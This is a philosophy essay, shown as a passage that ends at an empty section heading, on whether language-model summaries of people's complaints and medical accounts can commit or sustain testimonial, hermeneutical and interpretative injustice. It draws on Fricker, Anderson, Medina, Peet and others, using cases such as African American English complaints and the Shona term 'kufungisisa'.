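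Suppose somebody trains a parrot to squawk "Liar!" whenever a woman speaks. The parrot has not disbelieved any woman, because only a participant in the exchange can believe or disbelieve a speaker. A woman who heard it would have a complaint against the trainer, not the parrot. If a language model is no more a participant than the parrot, it can't deny a speaker the credibility she is due, because it could never have given her credibility.

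Fenoglio adds that better models would not change this. He borrows the idea of a language game from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that words get their meaning from shared practices. Fenoglio describes talking with a language model as a new kind of language game in which people alone judge whether an output is correct and are accountable for it, and the output matters only if they take it up. A full participant must be in a position where others can challenge and sanction what they say. "No behavioral evidence can satisfy a positional criterion", he writes, so even a model that passed every test of fair listening would not qualify. He leaves open whether a future institution could give a machine such a position.

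A company could already let a complaint proceed only if a model's summary makes it sound well founded. The employee's standing at work would then depend on the model's output, regardless of the model's philosophical status. Those who think only people can commit these injustices can accept this and blame the company, because it owed her a hearing and replaced the hearer with something that cannot give one.

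That reply is persuasive but too broad. If no model can listen to anyone, the company denies a hearing to every employee, including those whose summaries are perfect. The argument explains why somebody might resent having a machine process their complaint, but not why the woman who said "be messing" has a grievance that a colleague who said "keeps messing" lacks. Her case looked like testimonial injustice because of that difference.

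Löhr challenges the argument from the opposite side, doubting that people can take over every obligation a chatbot seems to have. Promises and assertions create obligations to particular people. If I tell you the bank is open on Sunday, I owe it to you, not to the public at large, to have a good reason for saying so. Löhr imagines a future home assistant, Alexa 2.0, which learns its owner's habits over a year. You tell it to have the oven on at six, and you come home to cold food. Amazon would owe you something if the product were defective, but it isn't, since its manual warned that it would make mistakes while learning. So you seem to have a complaint that nobody has to answer.

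Löhr concludes that we must either deny that such chatbots speak at all or broaden our notion of responsibility to include them. He prefers the second option, which would weaken the case for blaming only people. But the responsibility gap is narrower for restatements. The employee addressed her complaint to her employer, not the model, and buying software doesn't remove the employer's duty to consider it. A developer can also test a summariser on different dialects before releasing it, so the excuse that the product is still learning is less convincing.

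Therapy chatbots are harder for the people-only view to explain, because the patient confides in the chatbot itself and no person may ever read the conversation. De Proost and Pozzi argue that any full account of the ethics of such chatbots must include their potential to cause testimonial and hermeneutical injustice. Saying that chatbots cause injustice is a weaker claim than saying they commit it, but when a chatbot keeps misunderstanding a patient, there is no one using it as a tool, as an HR officer might, whom she could blame.

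### The people who vouch for a summary

If models are tools, the wrong must be committed by someone who builds, deploys or relies on them. Sparrow and Flenady's idea of vouching explains how a person can become responsible for words they didn't write. When the HR officer files the summary as a record of the complaint, "She claims her supervisor is changing her hours" becomes the company's account of what the employee said. If she disputes it, the officer might get some sympathy by saying that the software wrote it, but that is no reason to think the account is right.

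Sparrow and Flenady allow that a person of sound judgement may reasonably vouch for a machine that nobody understands, if they have watched it perform reliably over time. For summaries, much depends on whose accounts they watched it summarise. An officer who has checked 200 summaries of complaints in standard English has good grounds for trusting the next one of that kind, but hardly any for trusting a summary of a complaint in AAE. Sparrow and Flenady also worry about holding people to claims they had no means of checking. An officer who receives summaries without transcripts can't check them, so the fault seems to belong to whoever set up the system that way.

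*Testimonial injustice in medical machine learning* (Pozzi, 2023) describes how relying on a machine can lead a hearer to discount what a speaker says. In July 2020 an American hospital discharged a woman named Kathryn while her condition was still precarious, after telling her she probably didn't realise how high some of her risk scores were. The scores came from NarxCare, a commercial system that estimates how likely a patient is to misuse opioids. Pharmacies turned her away too. Kathryn knew she had never misused drugs, but her saying so could not outweigh the scores.

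Pozzi explains this with Fricker's idea of a marker of trustworthiness, a feature that hearers use as a shortcut when they decide whom to believe. In seventeenth-century England, being a gentleman was such a marker. A doctor hardly needs one when an X-ray shows a broken bone, but chronic pain often has no visible cause. The doctor then has little evidence except the patient's word, and uses the score to judge how far to trust it. In one study that Pozzi cites, clinicians said they declined to prescribe to new patients with worrying records unless the condition was acute and verifiable.

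Pozzi gives several reasons why the score shouldn't have this role. It applies correlations found across a population to a single person. It can draw on criminal history, which counts against racial minorities because American police watch them more closely. The company keeps the weights of its inputs secret, so doctors and patients can't check the result. Pozzi accepts that a doctor with good evidence that a patient is untrustworthy may disregard what the patient says, but she doesn't think a score of this kind is good evidence.

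The case supports the people-only view insofar as the physician is the one who withholds trust, but it fits less well because the physician may not be prejudiced. Some doctors surely look down on people they suspect of addiction, but others may trust an official-looking score, or fear the legal action that doctors labelled as overprescribers can face. Doctors also differ in how much choice they have. Pozzi notes that 13 states require healthcare workers to consult the prescription records. She concludes that injustice of this kind is no longer a matter between two people, because a single physician can do little about it. Her conclusion already differs considerably from the view that people commit the injustice using a tool.

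Kathryn also had an advantage over the employee because she was in the room. Her doctor heard her version as well as seeing the score, even if the doctor went with the score. A summary, by contrast, replaces the speaker's words, and she may never find out that it did.

### Opacity and the chance to answer back

Symons and Alvarado think these technologies endanger people's standing as knowers because they are opaque, meaning that those affected can't find out how a result came about. Their main example is Glenn Rodriguez, a New York prisoner with a record as a model of rehabilitation. The parole board turned him down because of his risk score from COMPAS, a program whose weights were a trade secret. By comparing his questionnaire with those of other prisoners, Rodriguez worked out that one answer was probably responsible for his score. A supervisor at the prison agreed and wrote a letter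 asking for a reassessment, but nothing changed.

Symons and Alvarado say that Rodriguez suffered a hermeneutical injustice, because the system kept him from understanding what it had done to him. This stretches Fricker's term, since Carmita Wood lacked a concept, while Rodriguez lacked only information that a company refused to release. Symons and Alvarado's account of everyone else in the case is more useful. The lawyer and the board members couldn't see how COMPAS worked either, so the technology diminished them as knowers too. Symons and Alvarado count this as a harm but not an injustice, because these people had chosen to take part and their freedom didn't depend on the result.

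Symons and Alvarado also give an example with much lower stakes. A dean must decide whether to make an offer to keep an art historian whom another university wants to hire. Analytics software reports that her departure would not affect the university's reputation. Her head of department, who knows the field, says that it would be a serious loss, but the dean follows the software. Symons and Alvarado suggest imagining a consultant in place of the software, with a checklist and no knowledge of art history. The dean's mistake is then obvious, and the head of department could at least have argued with the consultant about the criteria.

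One reply to the common defence that technology is innocent in itself is that a loaded gun is innocent too, but bringing one into a bar fight changes what happens. Someone who thinks that only people commit injustices can fully accept this reply. They can expect whoever handed over the gun to justify doing so without accusing the gun of assault.

The model's opacity matters less for restatements than this literature might suggest. Rodriguez could not have checked his score without the weights, but anyone who has both the employee's words and the summary can see within seconds that "be messing with" has become "is changing". The officer can't make that comparison without the transcript, and the employee can't because nobody has shown her the summary. The model's workings matter only for explaining why it wrote "claims".

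### When nobody in the chain is prejudiced

Everyone involved could still mean well. Suppose that the developer tested the summariser for bias with the usual methods and found none, that the employer bought it to deal with complaints faster, and that the HR officer has no prejudice against Black colleagues. The officer doesn't know that this employee speaks AAE, since the summary is in standard English. The officer reads "claims", feels a little doubtful, and puts the complaint at the bottom of the pile. If the employee had said "keeps messing", the summary would have used "says", and the complaint would have gone to the top.

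She has received less credibility than she was due because of her dialect. Yet the officer has made an innocent error, like the ethicist who took a man for a medic because of a misleading web page. If testimonial injustice requires a prejudiced person, this case qualifies only if someone earlier in the process was prejudiced.

The people whose writing trained the model did not commit Fricker's injustice against this woman, though some of them were surely prejudiced, because it is something a hearer does to a speaker and they never heard her. The developer's failure to test on AAE looks like negligence, and Fricker says that even hopeless carelessness is not testimonial injustice if no prejudice lies behind it. But a company that checks its product thoroughly for the customers it values, and never thinks of checking it for the others, is showing something closer to prejudice than the ethicist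 did with her hasty search.

Symons and Alvarado would have less difficulty here, because they don't require prejudice, only that someone's credibility is wrongly reduced because of a marginal or subordinate position. They therefore count the head of department as a victim of a mild testimonial injustice. This makes the category much larger, since many bosses overrule knowledgeable subordinates for bad reasons. Fricker would probably call most of those cases poor management rather than testimonial injustice.

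Once several AAE speakers have complained that their summaries misrepresent them, or a test has shown the 20-point difference imagined earlier, the employer has evidence. If it still trusts the summaries, it begins to resemble Solomon after he had studied beside capable women, and its conduct can count as an injustice on the people-only view.

On the people-only view, the employees whose complaints went to the bottom of the pile before anyone knew were unlucky. But bad luck doesn't usually affect only the speakers of one dialect, and Berenstain made much the same complaint about Fricker's treatment of illness. Anyone who can't accept that these employees were just unlucky has to accept that there can be an injustice with no unjust person behind it.

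## The view that the injustice is structural and needs no perpetrator

Fricker accepts that some epistemic injustices have no perpetrator. In her 2007 book, she writes, "No agent perpetrates hermeneutical injustice—it is a purely structural notion". On her view, Carmita Wood suffered such an injustice even if the official at the benefits office did nothing wrong. Medina quotes Fricker's statement in order to dispute it in *Imposed Silences and Shared Hermeneutical Responsibilities* (2013).

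The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats Fricker's comparison with a country that provides free health care but no dental care. Everyone there lacks free dentistry, but only people who can't afford a dentist suffer for it. Similarly, if a summariser worked well only with standard English, every employee would get the same software, but only those who don't use standard English would be disadvantaged by its limits.

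If Fricker is right, neither a person nor a language model can commit hermeneutical injustice, so we learn little about models by asking whether they can. It is more useful to ask whether models help keep the injustice going. The answer depends on what happens to people's words over many restatements, not on whether a model has attitudes or owes anybody anything.

Suppose a patient uses an unfamiliar word for her illness. A model drafts a clinical note from what she says, then a referral letter from the note, a case summary from the letter, and a paragraph of the health service's annual report from the summary. If each step has a 70% chance of preserving the word (an invented figure), the chance that it reaches the annual report is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. No single step looks seriously wrong, but an official who used the report to plan services would conclude that hardly any patients use the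 word.

### Anderson's extension to testimonial injustice

Testimonial injustice seems harder to treat as structural, because Fricker defines it by a hearer's prejudice. In *Epistemic Justice as a Virtue of Social Institutions*, Anderson (2012) argues that it can be structural too. She distinguishes transactional injustices, which one person does to another in an exchange, from structural ones, which lie in how institutions and social arrangements work.

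In one of her examples, a society denies some groups a decent education. When a question needs an educated judgement, a hearer who knows nothing else about a speaker may judge her credibility by her grammar, since people with more schooling tend to use standard forms. The hearer need not look down on anyone, and the speaker might follow the same rule herself. He still believes her less because she lacks standard grammar, a marker of credibility that society distributed unfairly when it denied her group a decent education.

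Anderson names two other causes, ethnocentrism, which is a bias in favour of one's own group, and shared reality bias, which is the tendency of people who spend a lot of time together to see the world alike. Both can be harmless and may even help colleagues working on a problem. They do damage when unequal groups live and work apart, because the advantaged group then neither trusts nor understands what the others say. Christman's (2012) *Comments on Elizabeth Anderson, “Epistemic Justice as a Virtue of Social Institutions”* explains that Anderson doesn't expect individuals to correct for this because they may not realise that their ease with some ways of talking has anything to do with segregation. She therefore wants more integrated institutions as well as better listeners.

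Fricker has since accommodated the idea. In a keynote abstract for the University of Bristol's *Understanding Epistemic Injustice*, she credits Anderson with the structural part of an expanded conception of testimonial injustice. In *Silence and Institutional Prejudice*, she argues that public institutions need the virtue of testimonial justice, and mentions complaints panels in particular. She thinks people lack political freedom if they can't get a fair hearing when they contest their treatment.

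Anderson's grammar example only partly fits the employee whose supervisor keeps messing with her hours. She doesn't need an education to know that her shifts keep changing, so her grammar is not a useful guide to whether to believe her. Speaking AAE also doesn't show that someone is badly educated. An HR officer who doubted her because of her grammar would be making a mistake, whereas Anderson's hearer may be reasoning well.

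A summariser changes which markers the officer sees, though. If it turns every account into standard prose, the officer never sees the habitual "be", which could help AAE speakers. But suppose it summarises complaints in standard English precisely, and complaints in AAE vaguely and with the word "claims". A clear summary then becomes a marker of credibility itself, and employees have unequal access to it. An officer who deals with the clearest complaints first is following a sensible rule, as Anderson's hearer was.

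On Anderson's account, the employee whose complaint went to the bottom of the pile can have suffered an injustice without the officer having committed one. This explains the hardest case for the people-only view, in which nobody in the chain was prejudiced. It still matters why the summariser did worse with AAE. If it did worse because AAE speakers have had less access to the schools, offices and publishers whose writing trained the model, then an old injustice has produced a new one, as in Anderson's example.

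### How shared concepts get lost

Milano and Prunkl, in *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice*, are more concerned with concepts than with credibility. Profiling means using personal data to infer things about someone, for example in order to choose which adverts or videos to show them. To explain how it could cause hermeneutical injustice, Milano and Prunkl set out an idealised history of a concept:

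1. People form the concept, as Lin Farley and the women around her did with "sexual harassment".
2. Society at large takes it up. This step can fail if a dominant group ignores or misunderstands the people who formed it.
3. Individuals apply it to their own lives. This can fail even when the concept is common knowledge. In the television series *Sex Education*, Aimee is sexually assaulted on a bus and can't make sense of what happened, although everyone around her has the concept of sexual abuse.

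All of this depends on what Milano and Prunkl call epistemic infrastructure, meaning the schools, libraries, networks and meetings that let people compare experiences. The internet has added a great deal to it, but profiling takes some away by isolating people, a condition they call epistemic fragmentation. Everyone in a seminar room knows what the others have just heard, but a person watching a video that YouTube recommended doesn't know what it recommends to anyone else. Someone who sees adverts only for badly paid jobs can't easily find out that other people see adverts for better ones.

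Summaries of complaints could isolate employees from one another in much the same way. Each summary goes to an officer, and the employee may never see her own, let alone a colleague's, whereas Wood knew what she had told the benefits office. If summaries dropped the habitual "be" from the complaints of 20 AAE speakers at a company, none of the speakers could see the pattern, and they would have no particular reason to meet and look for it.

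Another of Milano and Prunkl's points applies more directly to language models. Machine learning relies on statistics, so a group represented by little or poor data can't contribute to the result on equal terms. They regard this as hermeneutical marginalisation in Fricker's sense. That is a stretch for a system that only recommends songs, but much less so for one that drafts the records from which doctors and officials learn what people's lives are like.

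Miragoli (2024), in *Conformism, Ignorance & Injustice*, gives a reason to expect AI systems to favour the majority whatever their developers think. He doubts that developer bias fully explains this, because developers often can't work out why a system has picked up a prejudice. He instead attributes it to epistemic conformism, a tendency to treat information as relevant only if, and because, it is statistically dominant. Miragoli grants that attributing such a trait to a machine is contentious, and asks only for an analogy with human conformists.

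One of his examples is a restatement in another language. Hungarian pronouns don't distinguish "he" from "she", so Google Translate had to add a gender when users gave it a list of Hungarian sentences. Its English version used "she" for the people described as beautiful or as a cleaner, and "he" for those described as clever or as a professor. The translation followed a common stereotype and attributed to the writer something the writer had not said.

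But "only" is too strong for a language model that summarises. When a patient says "kufungisisa", the word becomes much more likely to appear in the summary, even if it was rare in training. A summariser's conformism is better described as a tendency to use the common word, which the wording of the account may or may not outweigh. Even a weak tendency could matter if it always went in the same direction, as the 70% example shows.

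Miragoli also names two injustices that Fricker's list leaves out. A person suffers zetetic injustice (from the Greek for inquiry) when something unjustly obstructs their attempt to find things out. His example is Irina, a girl who searches Google to understand her feelings for other girls and finds mostly heterosexual perspectives and sexualised material. Testimonial spurning occurs when something unjustly prevents people from achieving what they have a right to achieve with their words. This could happen to the employee, who complained in order to get an investigation. If the summary makes a pattern of interference sound like one change to the rota, the officer may believe all of it and still see no reason to investigate.

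### Testimony in government systems

Miragoli's other opening example is Negasi, a young Ethiopian who seeks asylum in Germany. He has the right credentials and his story is true, but a fully automated procedure turns him down. Negasi is invented, but *Testimonial Injustice in Governmental AI Systems* (2023) examines real government technologies that test or contest what people say about themselves. It identifies three manoeuvres, obviation, diminishment and impugnment, and describes the systems as bypassing, undermining and challenging testimony. Presumably, an office obviates a claimant's testimony if it decides from her records without asking her, diminishes it if it lets a score outweigh her statement, and impugns it if it uses software to look for signs that she is lying.

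A summariser doesn't fit neatly into any of these, since its only evidence is the claimant's own account. But it can make the first two more likely. An official who has a summary has less reason to read the claimant's full account, and a precise-looking score can more easily outweigh a vague summary. *Testimonial Injustice in Governmental AI Systems* concludes that more virtuous practice won't easily correct such injustices and that they need other governance responses. This is close to Anderson's conclusion. Even a fair-minded official can't give proper weight to something the summary left out.

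### Whether structure excuses everyone

Lin and Chen (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society*, draw on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young to answer the objection that, if nobody perpetrates the injustice, the developer who never tested the summariser on AAE and the employer who bought it seem to bear no responsibility. Young imagined a mother called Sandy who becomes homeless although no landlord or estate agent mistreats her. Rents are high, landlords want a deposit, and she needs a home that is suitable for her children and lets her get to work. Each of these facts may involve no wrongdoing, but together they leave people in her position vulnerable to homelessness.

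Young holds that a social structure exists only because people keep acting in the ways that make it up. Lin and Chen infer that everyone who takes part in an unjust structure shares a responsibility to help reform it, even if they have done nothing blameworthy. They apply this to medical AI, which tends to reflect the priorities of medical research. In the United States, research on cystic fibrosis, which mostly affects white people, gets 3.4 times as much money per patient as research on sickle cell anaemia, which mostly affects Black people and is about as severe. Perhaps no single grant was biased, but the people who award grants can still change how the money is divided overall.

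This kind of responsibility is real but limited. It gives the developer a reason to test the next version on African American English, but it leaves the employee with nobody to be angry with. The structural view also allows ordinary blame, for example of an employer who knowingly keeps relying on biased summaries.

Fricker compares gaps in shared concepts to holes in the ozone layer, which burn the people who live under them. Medina accepts the comparison but points out that ozone holes result at least partly from what people do. In his view, hearers keep the gaps open whenever they ignore or reinterpret a halting attempt to explain something, as when someone treats a woman's complaint of harassment as an overreaction to "harmless flirting". He calls such hearers "co-perpetrators" of hermeneutical injustice, even if they mean well and don't know what they are doing.

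Medina's argument relies on Fricker's own remedy, that hearers be patient with speakers who struggle to explain themselves. He reasons that if people can do this well, they can also do it badly, and then they bear some responsibility for the result. That responsibility is shared and heavily qualified. It falls most heavily on institutions and people with power, and hearers owe more effort to more marginalised speakers. Beverley similarly concludes in *Speak No Evil* that some individuals may bear substantial responsibilities even where the injustice is structural.

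"Co-perpetrator" seems too harsh for a doctor who saw a patient with post-partum depression before medicine had recognised it and did her best to understand. Medina partly allows for this, because he doesn't expect hearers to become fully open at once and blames only those who make no effort at all. His argument is more convincing where the means of understanding are available, as they usually are with restatements. An HR officer who wonders what "changing her hours" meant can ask for the transcript, if the employer has kept it.

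On Medina's account, a language model isn't a co-perpetrator. Following the philosopher Judith Butler, he says that speakers have to repeat the meanings they inherit but can choose how to repeat them, so they are not "symbolic automata". A language model comes close to being one. Its developers and users have the choice Medina describes, because they decide what to train it on and what instructions to give it. His position is therefore close to the people-only view, but he can hold those people responsible without showing that any of them was prejudiced.

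Christman adds that structural remedies also depend on individuals. He thinks affirmative action in the United States has struggled partly because many white people don't share the motive behind it. A rule that officers must read the transcript would probably struggle too if the officers saw no point in it.

### Whether every unequal outcome becomes an injustice

No summariser will serve everyone equally well. When one garbles a wine merchant's jargon, he gets a worse summary than his neighbour does, but it would be silly to call that an injustice. If injustice needs no perpetrator, some other condition must exclude such cases.

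Young's definition requires social processes that put large groups under a systematic threat of domination or deprivation while widening the opportunities of others. Clanchy (2023), in *Whose Hermeneutical Marginalization*, gives a condition that suits restatements better. A person who can't make something significant about themselves understood can suffer a hermeneutical injustice so long as the difficulty results from the marginalisation of some group, even one they don't belong to. A white aid worker who grew up in Harare and thinks of her own distress as kufungisisa could suffer the same injustice as her Shona neighbour if a summary replaced the word. The wine merchant suffers no such injustice, because wine merchants haven't been excluded from public life.

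Christman raises the harder case of people who want surgeons to amputate a healthy limb because it feels foreign to them, and who say that the medical profession has unjustly failed to hear them. He argues that until a society has discussed such a claim thoroughly, nobody can tell whether it expresses a genuine interest that the language can't yet capture or is only special pleading. So nobody should presume that leaving it out of the language is unjust.

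This is a good reason to be cautious about what society should conclude, but a much weaker reason to leave a claim out of a summary, because the discussion Christman wants depends on a record of what people said. For example, a doctor can note a patient's request for an amputation in the patient's own terms and still refuse it.

### The Shona speaker's summary

Kufungisisa is an easier case than Christman's. The speaker said she had had it since burial rites were left undone, and the model wrote "Reports depression after a bereavement." Shona speakers had already formed the concept, DSM-5 lists it, and she applied it to herself without difficulty. Milano and Prunkl's three steps had all gone reasonably well, and the summary undid the last one.

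Fricker defines hermeneutical injustice by what "collective understanding" lacks, and Medina asks whose understanding she means. A complex society contains many groups with their own concepts, so the same experience can be clear to one audience and obscure to another. A clinician in Harare who read the summary might guess at the rest of the story and ask about the rites, but one in Leeds probably wouldn't.

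Medina also distinguishes informants, who supply information, from inquirers, who interpret it, and warns that people can be disadvantaged when they are heard only as informants. The summary includes the patient's distress and the death but omits her view of how they are connected. Anyone who relied on it would be treating her as a source of symptoms and leaving the explanation to others.

Whether this is an injustice on the structural view depends on why the model used "depression". Lin and Chen note that low-income countries have fewer electronic health records, which steers developers towards the medical problems of rich countries. A model trained on such records would have had many examples of "depression" and hardly any of kufungisisa. If that is why it dropped the word, the loss results from the marginal place of Zimbabwean patients and doctors in medical writing, and Clanchy's condition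 is met. If the clinic had asked for a diagnostic label in five words, that instruction might be a better explanation.

A tired human note-taker might have written the same five words, but note-takers differ, and over thousands of patients some would keep the term in their records. A single model used at many clinics would probably make much the same choice at all of them. Medina puts a good deal of hope in concepts that survive in "obscure corners of the social fabric", and a widely used summariser could leave fewer places for them to survive.

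The patient mentioned a family's neglected duties, and nobody asked her whether to leave them out. She might not have minded the omission. Medina points out that marginalised people sometimes keep things from outsiders to protect themselves, and the patient may have preferred that the clinic not hear about those duties.

The structural view explains well how a word like *kufungisisa* could disappear from a country's medical records with no one to blame. It is less useful for this patient, whose simpler complaint is that the summary wrongly lists depression as something she reported. Some philosophers use the term contributory injustice for cases where a hearer uses ill-suited concepts even though the speaker's own group has made better ones available. This account again focuses on the hearer's role.

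## The view that misreading, not disbelief, is the right charge

The Shona patient can object that her summary attributes to her something she didn't say. Her objection holds whether or not anyone believed her, and she can make it without knowing whether the model, the clinic or the history of medical writing is to blame. Readers rely on a paraphrase to learn what a speaker meant, and they need to know that before deciding whether to believe it, so a restatement can go wrong before anyone judges the speaker's credibility.

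Trusting a speaker more does not correct a misreading. Suppose an employee writes that her supervisor "keeps messing with" her hours, and a model's summary says the supervisor "is changing" them. An HR officer who has resolved to believe every employee will then firmly believe something she didn't say. Peet makes this point against Fricker in *Epistemic Injustice in Utterance Interpretation*. Fricker advises hearers who suspect themselves of prejudice to give the speaker more credibility. Peet replies that if they have also misread the speaker, they acquire false beliefs, and she still hasn't got her knowledge across. He adds that credibility lies on a scale, unlike meaning. The officer can mentally upgrade "claims" to "says", but can't recover "keeps messing with" from "is changing" by trusting the employee more.

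### Peet's interpretative injustice

Interpretative injustice occurs when prejudicial stereotypes make a hearer attribute to a speaker a message the speaker did not intend. Peet illustrates it by altering the trial in *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Suppose Tom Robinson had explained his visits by saying that Mayella Ewell "seemed vulnerable", meaning that she needed help. Jurors who thought of Black men as predators would have taken this as an admission that he saw an easy target, and they would have believed the admission even though he never made it.

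Hearers rely most on assumptions about the speaker when it is unclear what the speaker means. Peet's examples include words whose meaning depends on context, loose talk, unfamiliar dialects and accents, noisy rooms, and implicature, which is what people convey without stating it. He uses relevance theory, an account of how people understand each other, to explain how stereotypes affect interpretation. According to the theory, hearers consider possible meanings in order of how readily they come to mind and accept the first that is relevant enough. "Betty walked to the edge of the cliff and jumped" could describe a hop on the spot, but nobody would settle on that meaning in a conversation about Betty's suicide. A stereotype can change the order, so that a wrong meaning comes to mind first and the hearer accepts it without considering others.

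There is some evidence that hearers use a speaker's identity this early. In one experiment that Peet cites, the sentence "I have a large tattoo on my back", spoken in an upper-class accent, produced the same type of brain response as a sentence that makes no sense. His evidence that identity leads to unfair misreading is weaker. Investors rated identical business pitches as more logical and factual when men gave them than when women did. Peet infers that the investors took the men and women to be saying different things, perhaps hearing "we aim to" as a plan from a man and as a hope from a woman. But they may have understood the pitches the same way and trusted the women less.

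One of Peet's invented cases separates misreading from disbelief better. A Black student uses the word "hegemony" in a social studies class. The supply teacher doesn't know the word, assumes it has something to do with urban culture, and moves on. She may consider him a good authority on urban culture, in which case she has not given him too little credibility. This is how interpretative injustice differs from Fricker's testimonial injustice. It differs from her hermeneutical injustice because it can happen whatever concepts a society has. Peet notes, though, that most of his own cases would count as hermeneutical injustice under Medina's broader definition, which covers wrongful obstacles to being understood.

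People can misread a remark that wasn't addressed to them. Amia manages a restaurant where all the waiting staff are women, and she tells her deputy, "I need a man." The deputy understands, but a chef who doubts that women can run restaurants overhears her and concludes that she wants a man to take charge. Unlike the chef, a summariser comes between the speaker and the person she is addressing, who may receive only the summary.

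Peet describes three harms, and restatements could cause all of them. People who are misread can't pass on what they know. They also become answerable for things they never said. Suppose HR checks the rota, finds one authorised change and closes the case. When the employee protests that this has been going on for months, she seems to be changing her story, because her file describes a single change. Peet observes that a group with a reputation for dishonesty will find such corrections especially hard to make, because each one looks like an evasion.

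Misreading also strengthens the prejudice behind it. Peet imagines two equally good informants, Max and Sally. If we interpret Sally less charitably, she will more often seem to say things that are implausible or turn out to be false, and we will end up with what look like good reasons to trust Max more. Similarly, an officer who has read fifty vague summaries of complaints by AAE speakers could conclude, from what seems to be experience, that these speakers' complaints tend to be weak.

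Peet's argument also answers the objection that a doctor in Leeds would never have understood "kufungisisa" anyway. He compares prejudiced misreading of an unclear speaker to throwing away someone's lottery ticket because of their race. The ticket would probably have lost, but its owner was entitled to the chance. The patient had a better chance than the ticket's owner, since the doctor could have looked the word up.

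### Whether a model's associations can amount to a stereotype

Peet's definition requires a prejudicial stereotype, which for him, as for Fricker, is a generalisation about a group that resists evidence. A hearer need not believe the generalisation, because a set of associations can embody it, as when someone associates "black" with "crime", "gun" and "drugs". Language models contain associations between words, learned from people's writing. Peet's rough definition also leaves out the ill feeling towards a group that Fricker's fuller one requires, which is hard to attribute to a summariser. It is therefore easier to argue that models meet Peet's definition than that they commit testimonial injustice.

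It is still not enough for a model to misread an AAE speaker. The misreading has to come from associations about her group, and it could come from ignorance of her grammar. The rule for updating odds shows the difference. Suppose "My supervisor be messing with my hours" could describe either a pattern or a single change. Then

odds of a pattern, given her words = odds of a pattern beforehand × P(her words | pattern) / P(her words | single change)

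The fraction depends on whether the hearer knows the dialect, and the odds beforehand depend on what the hearer expects someone like her to complain about. Suppose, with invented figures, that a hearer who knows habitual "be" puts the fraction at 9. If that hearer starts with even odds, the result is 9 to 1, or a 90% chance that she means a pattern. A hearer who also starts with even odds but doesn't know the construction puts the fraction at 1 and stays at 50%. A third hearer knows the grammar perfectly but thinks that employees like her make a fuss about nothing, and so starts at 1 to 9. That hearer also ends at 50%, because 1/9 × 9 = 1.

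The ignorant hearer and the contemptuous one are equally likely to misunderstand her, but only the contemptuous one fits Peet's definition. Comparing summaries of "be messing" with summaries of "keeps messing" therefore can't establish interpretative injustice, because ignorance and contempt would both produce a gap. A better test would keep the words the same and change the speaker. The model could be given "My supervisor is messing with my hours", which may describe one occasion or many, and told in half the trials that the employee is Black and in the other half that she is white. If the model more often reduced the Black employee's complaint to a single incident, ignorance of dialect could not be the reason. The associations behind the difference would also have to resist evidence, and Arnold and colleagues' urn game suggests that some associations don't.

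Peet says the harm is unfair because it results from a fault in the hearer and not from bad luck. "Fault" could mean a moral failing or just a defect, like a fault in a car's brakes. Models have defects. But if a defect is enough, ignorance of habitual "be" is a fault too, and there is no reason to require a stereotype.

### Misreading without prejudice

Dominik (2025), in *Interpretive injustice*, drops the requirement of prejudice. He defines the injustice as interpreting an utterance from one sociolinguistic group using another group's hermeneutical resources, despite relevant differences between them. He imagines a society in which most people are atheists. A member of a religious minority talks about grace and virtue, hoping to win converts, and a well-meaning member of the majority summarises the talk in secular terms. The summary changes what the speaker was saying, because the speaker's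 idea of grace is connected to God and tranquillity, and the secular vocabulary has no such connections.

The Shona patient's summary is similar, because it turns neglected burial rites into "a bereavement". Dominik distinguishes two ways this can happen. In ignorance, the interpreter's group has no matching concept, so the speaker's word means nothing to them. In misinterpretation, the interpreter has a concept that seems to match but has different implications. Dominik finds some arrogance in misinterpretation, because the interpreter claims to understand an experience better than the person who had it. That is a little hard on doctors, since patients often consult them to understand their experiences better. A doctor may conclude that the Shona patient is depressed, as long as the record doesn't attribute that conclusion to her.

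Dominik is also interested in speakers who are not passing on knowledge, such as those asking a question or lying. Including them seems right for restatements. Even if the employee had made up her complaint, HR would need to know what she had alleged in order to investigate it.

If a language model can interpret anything, it easily meets Dominik's definition, because he says nothing about motives. But the definition is too broad. He holds that a member of a marginalised group can do this injustice to a member of a dominant one, and that a single instance is enough. If wine merchants count as a sociolinguistic group, even garbling their jargon is an injustice. Dominik argues that a single misinterpretation can be wrong, just as a single physical assault is wrong without belonging to any pattern. But an assault is deliberate, and his definition also covers innocent mistakes. He describes well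 what a speaker loses when someone misreads her, but he doesn't show that every such loss is an injustice.

### Concepts that the restater leaves unused

The obvious way to narrow Dominik's definition is to ask why the interpreter used the wrong concept. *Two kinds of unknowing* (2011) argues that Fricker's original account offers little help here because it treats dominant groups' concepts as if everyone shared them. When a marginalised group understands its own experience but still goes unheard, the ignorance belongs to the dominant group, whose members can be to blame for it.

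The philosopher Gaile Pohlhaus describes one version of this blameworthy ignorance in *Relational Knowing and Epistemic Injustice* (2012). In what she calls wilful hermeneutical ignorance, people in dominant positions refuse to acknowledge concepts that marginalised people have developed from their own experience, and so continue to misunderstand whole parts of the world. Dotson's *A Cautionary Tale* (2012) introduced the term contributory injustice for the wrong this does to the speaker, who is prevented from adding to shared understanding. Suppose an asylum seeker can point to concepts that make the danger in her country plain, but officials reject her claim using their own categories, which don't recognise that danger. By refusing to learn her concepts, the officials show wilful hermeneutical ignorance and do her a contributory injustice.

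Both terms seem to require a choice, but Hardalupas (2024), *Contributory Injustice, Epistemic Calcification, and the Use of AI Systems in Healthcare*, shows that how much of a choice is unclear. Early in the pandemic, some patients had COVID-19 symptoms for more than 28 days, which doctors' understanding of the disease didn't allow for. The patients catalogued their symptoms and defined the condition as Long COVID. Hardalupas first defines contributory injustice as choosing to ignore such alternatives, but then puts the doctors' failure down partly to "intentional or non-intentional ignorance". A doctor who had never come across the patients' work hadn't chosen to ignore it. If unintentional ignorance is enough, a model can commit contributory injustice as easily as that doctor could, but the injustice then need not be wilful.

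Failing to use a concept isn't the same as refusing it, though a model that can explain kufungisisa when asked and still writes "depression" in a summary looks more like someone refusing than the uninformed doctor does. Some models write out reasoning before they answer, which could supply better evidence of refusal. If that reasoning raised the option of keeping the patient's word and rejected it as unsuitable for a medical record, "refusal" would be a fair description, though a sceptic about machine attitudes would still not take the word literally.

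The clinic is much easier to call willful than the model. Once its managers know that the summaries drop patients' own terms, and that a one-line instruction would probably keep most of them, they are acting deliberately if they leave the instruction out.

### Loss without a refusal

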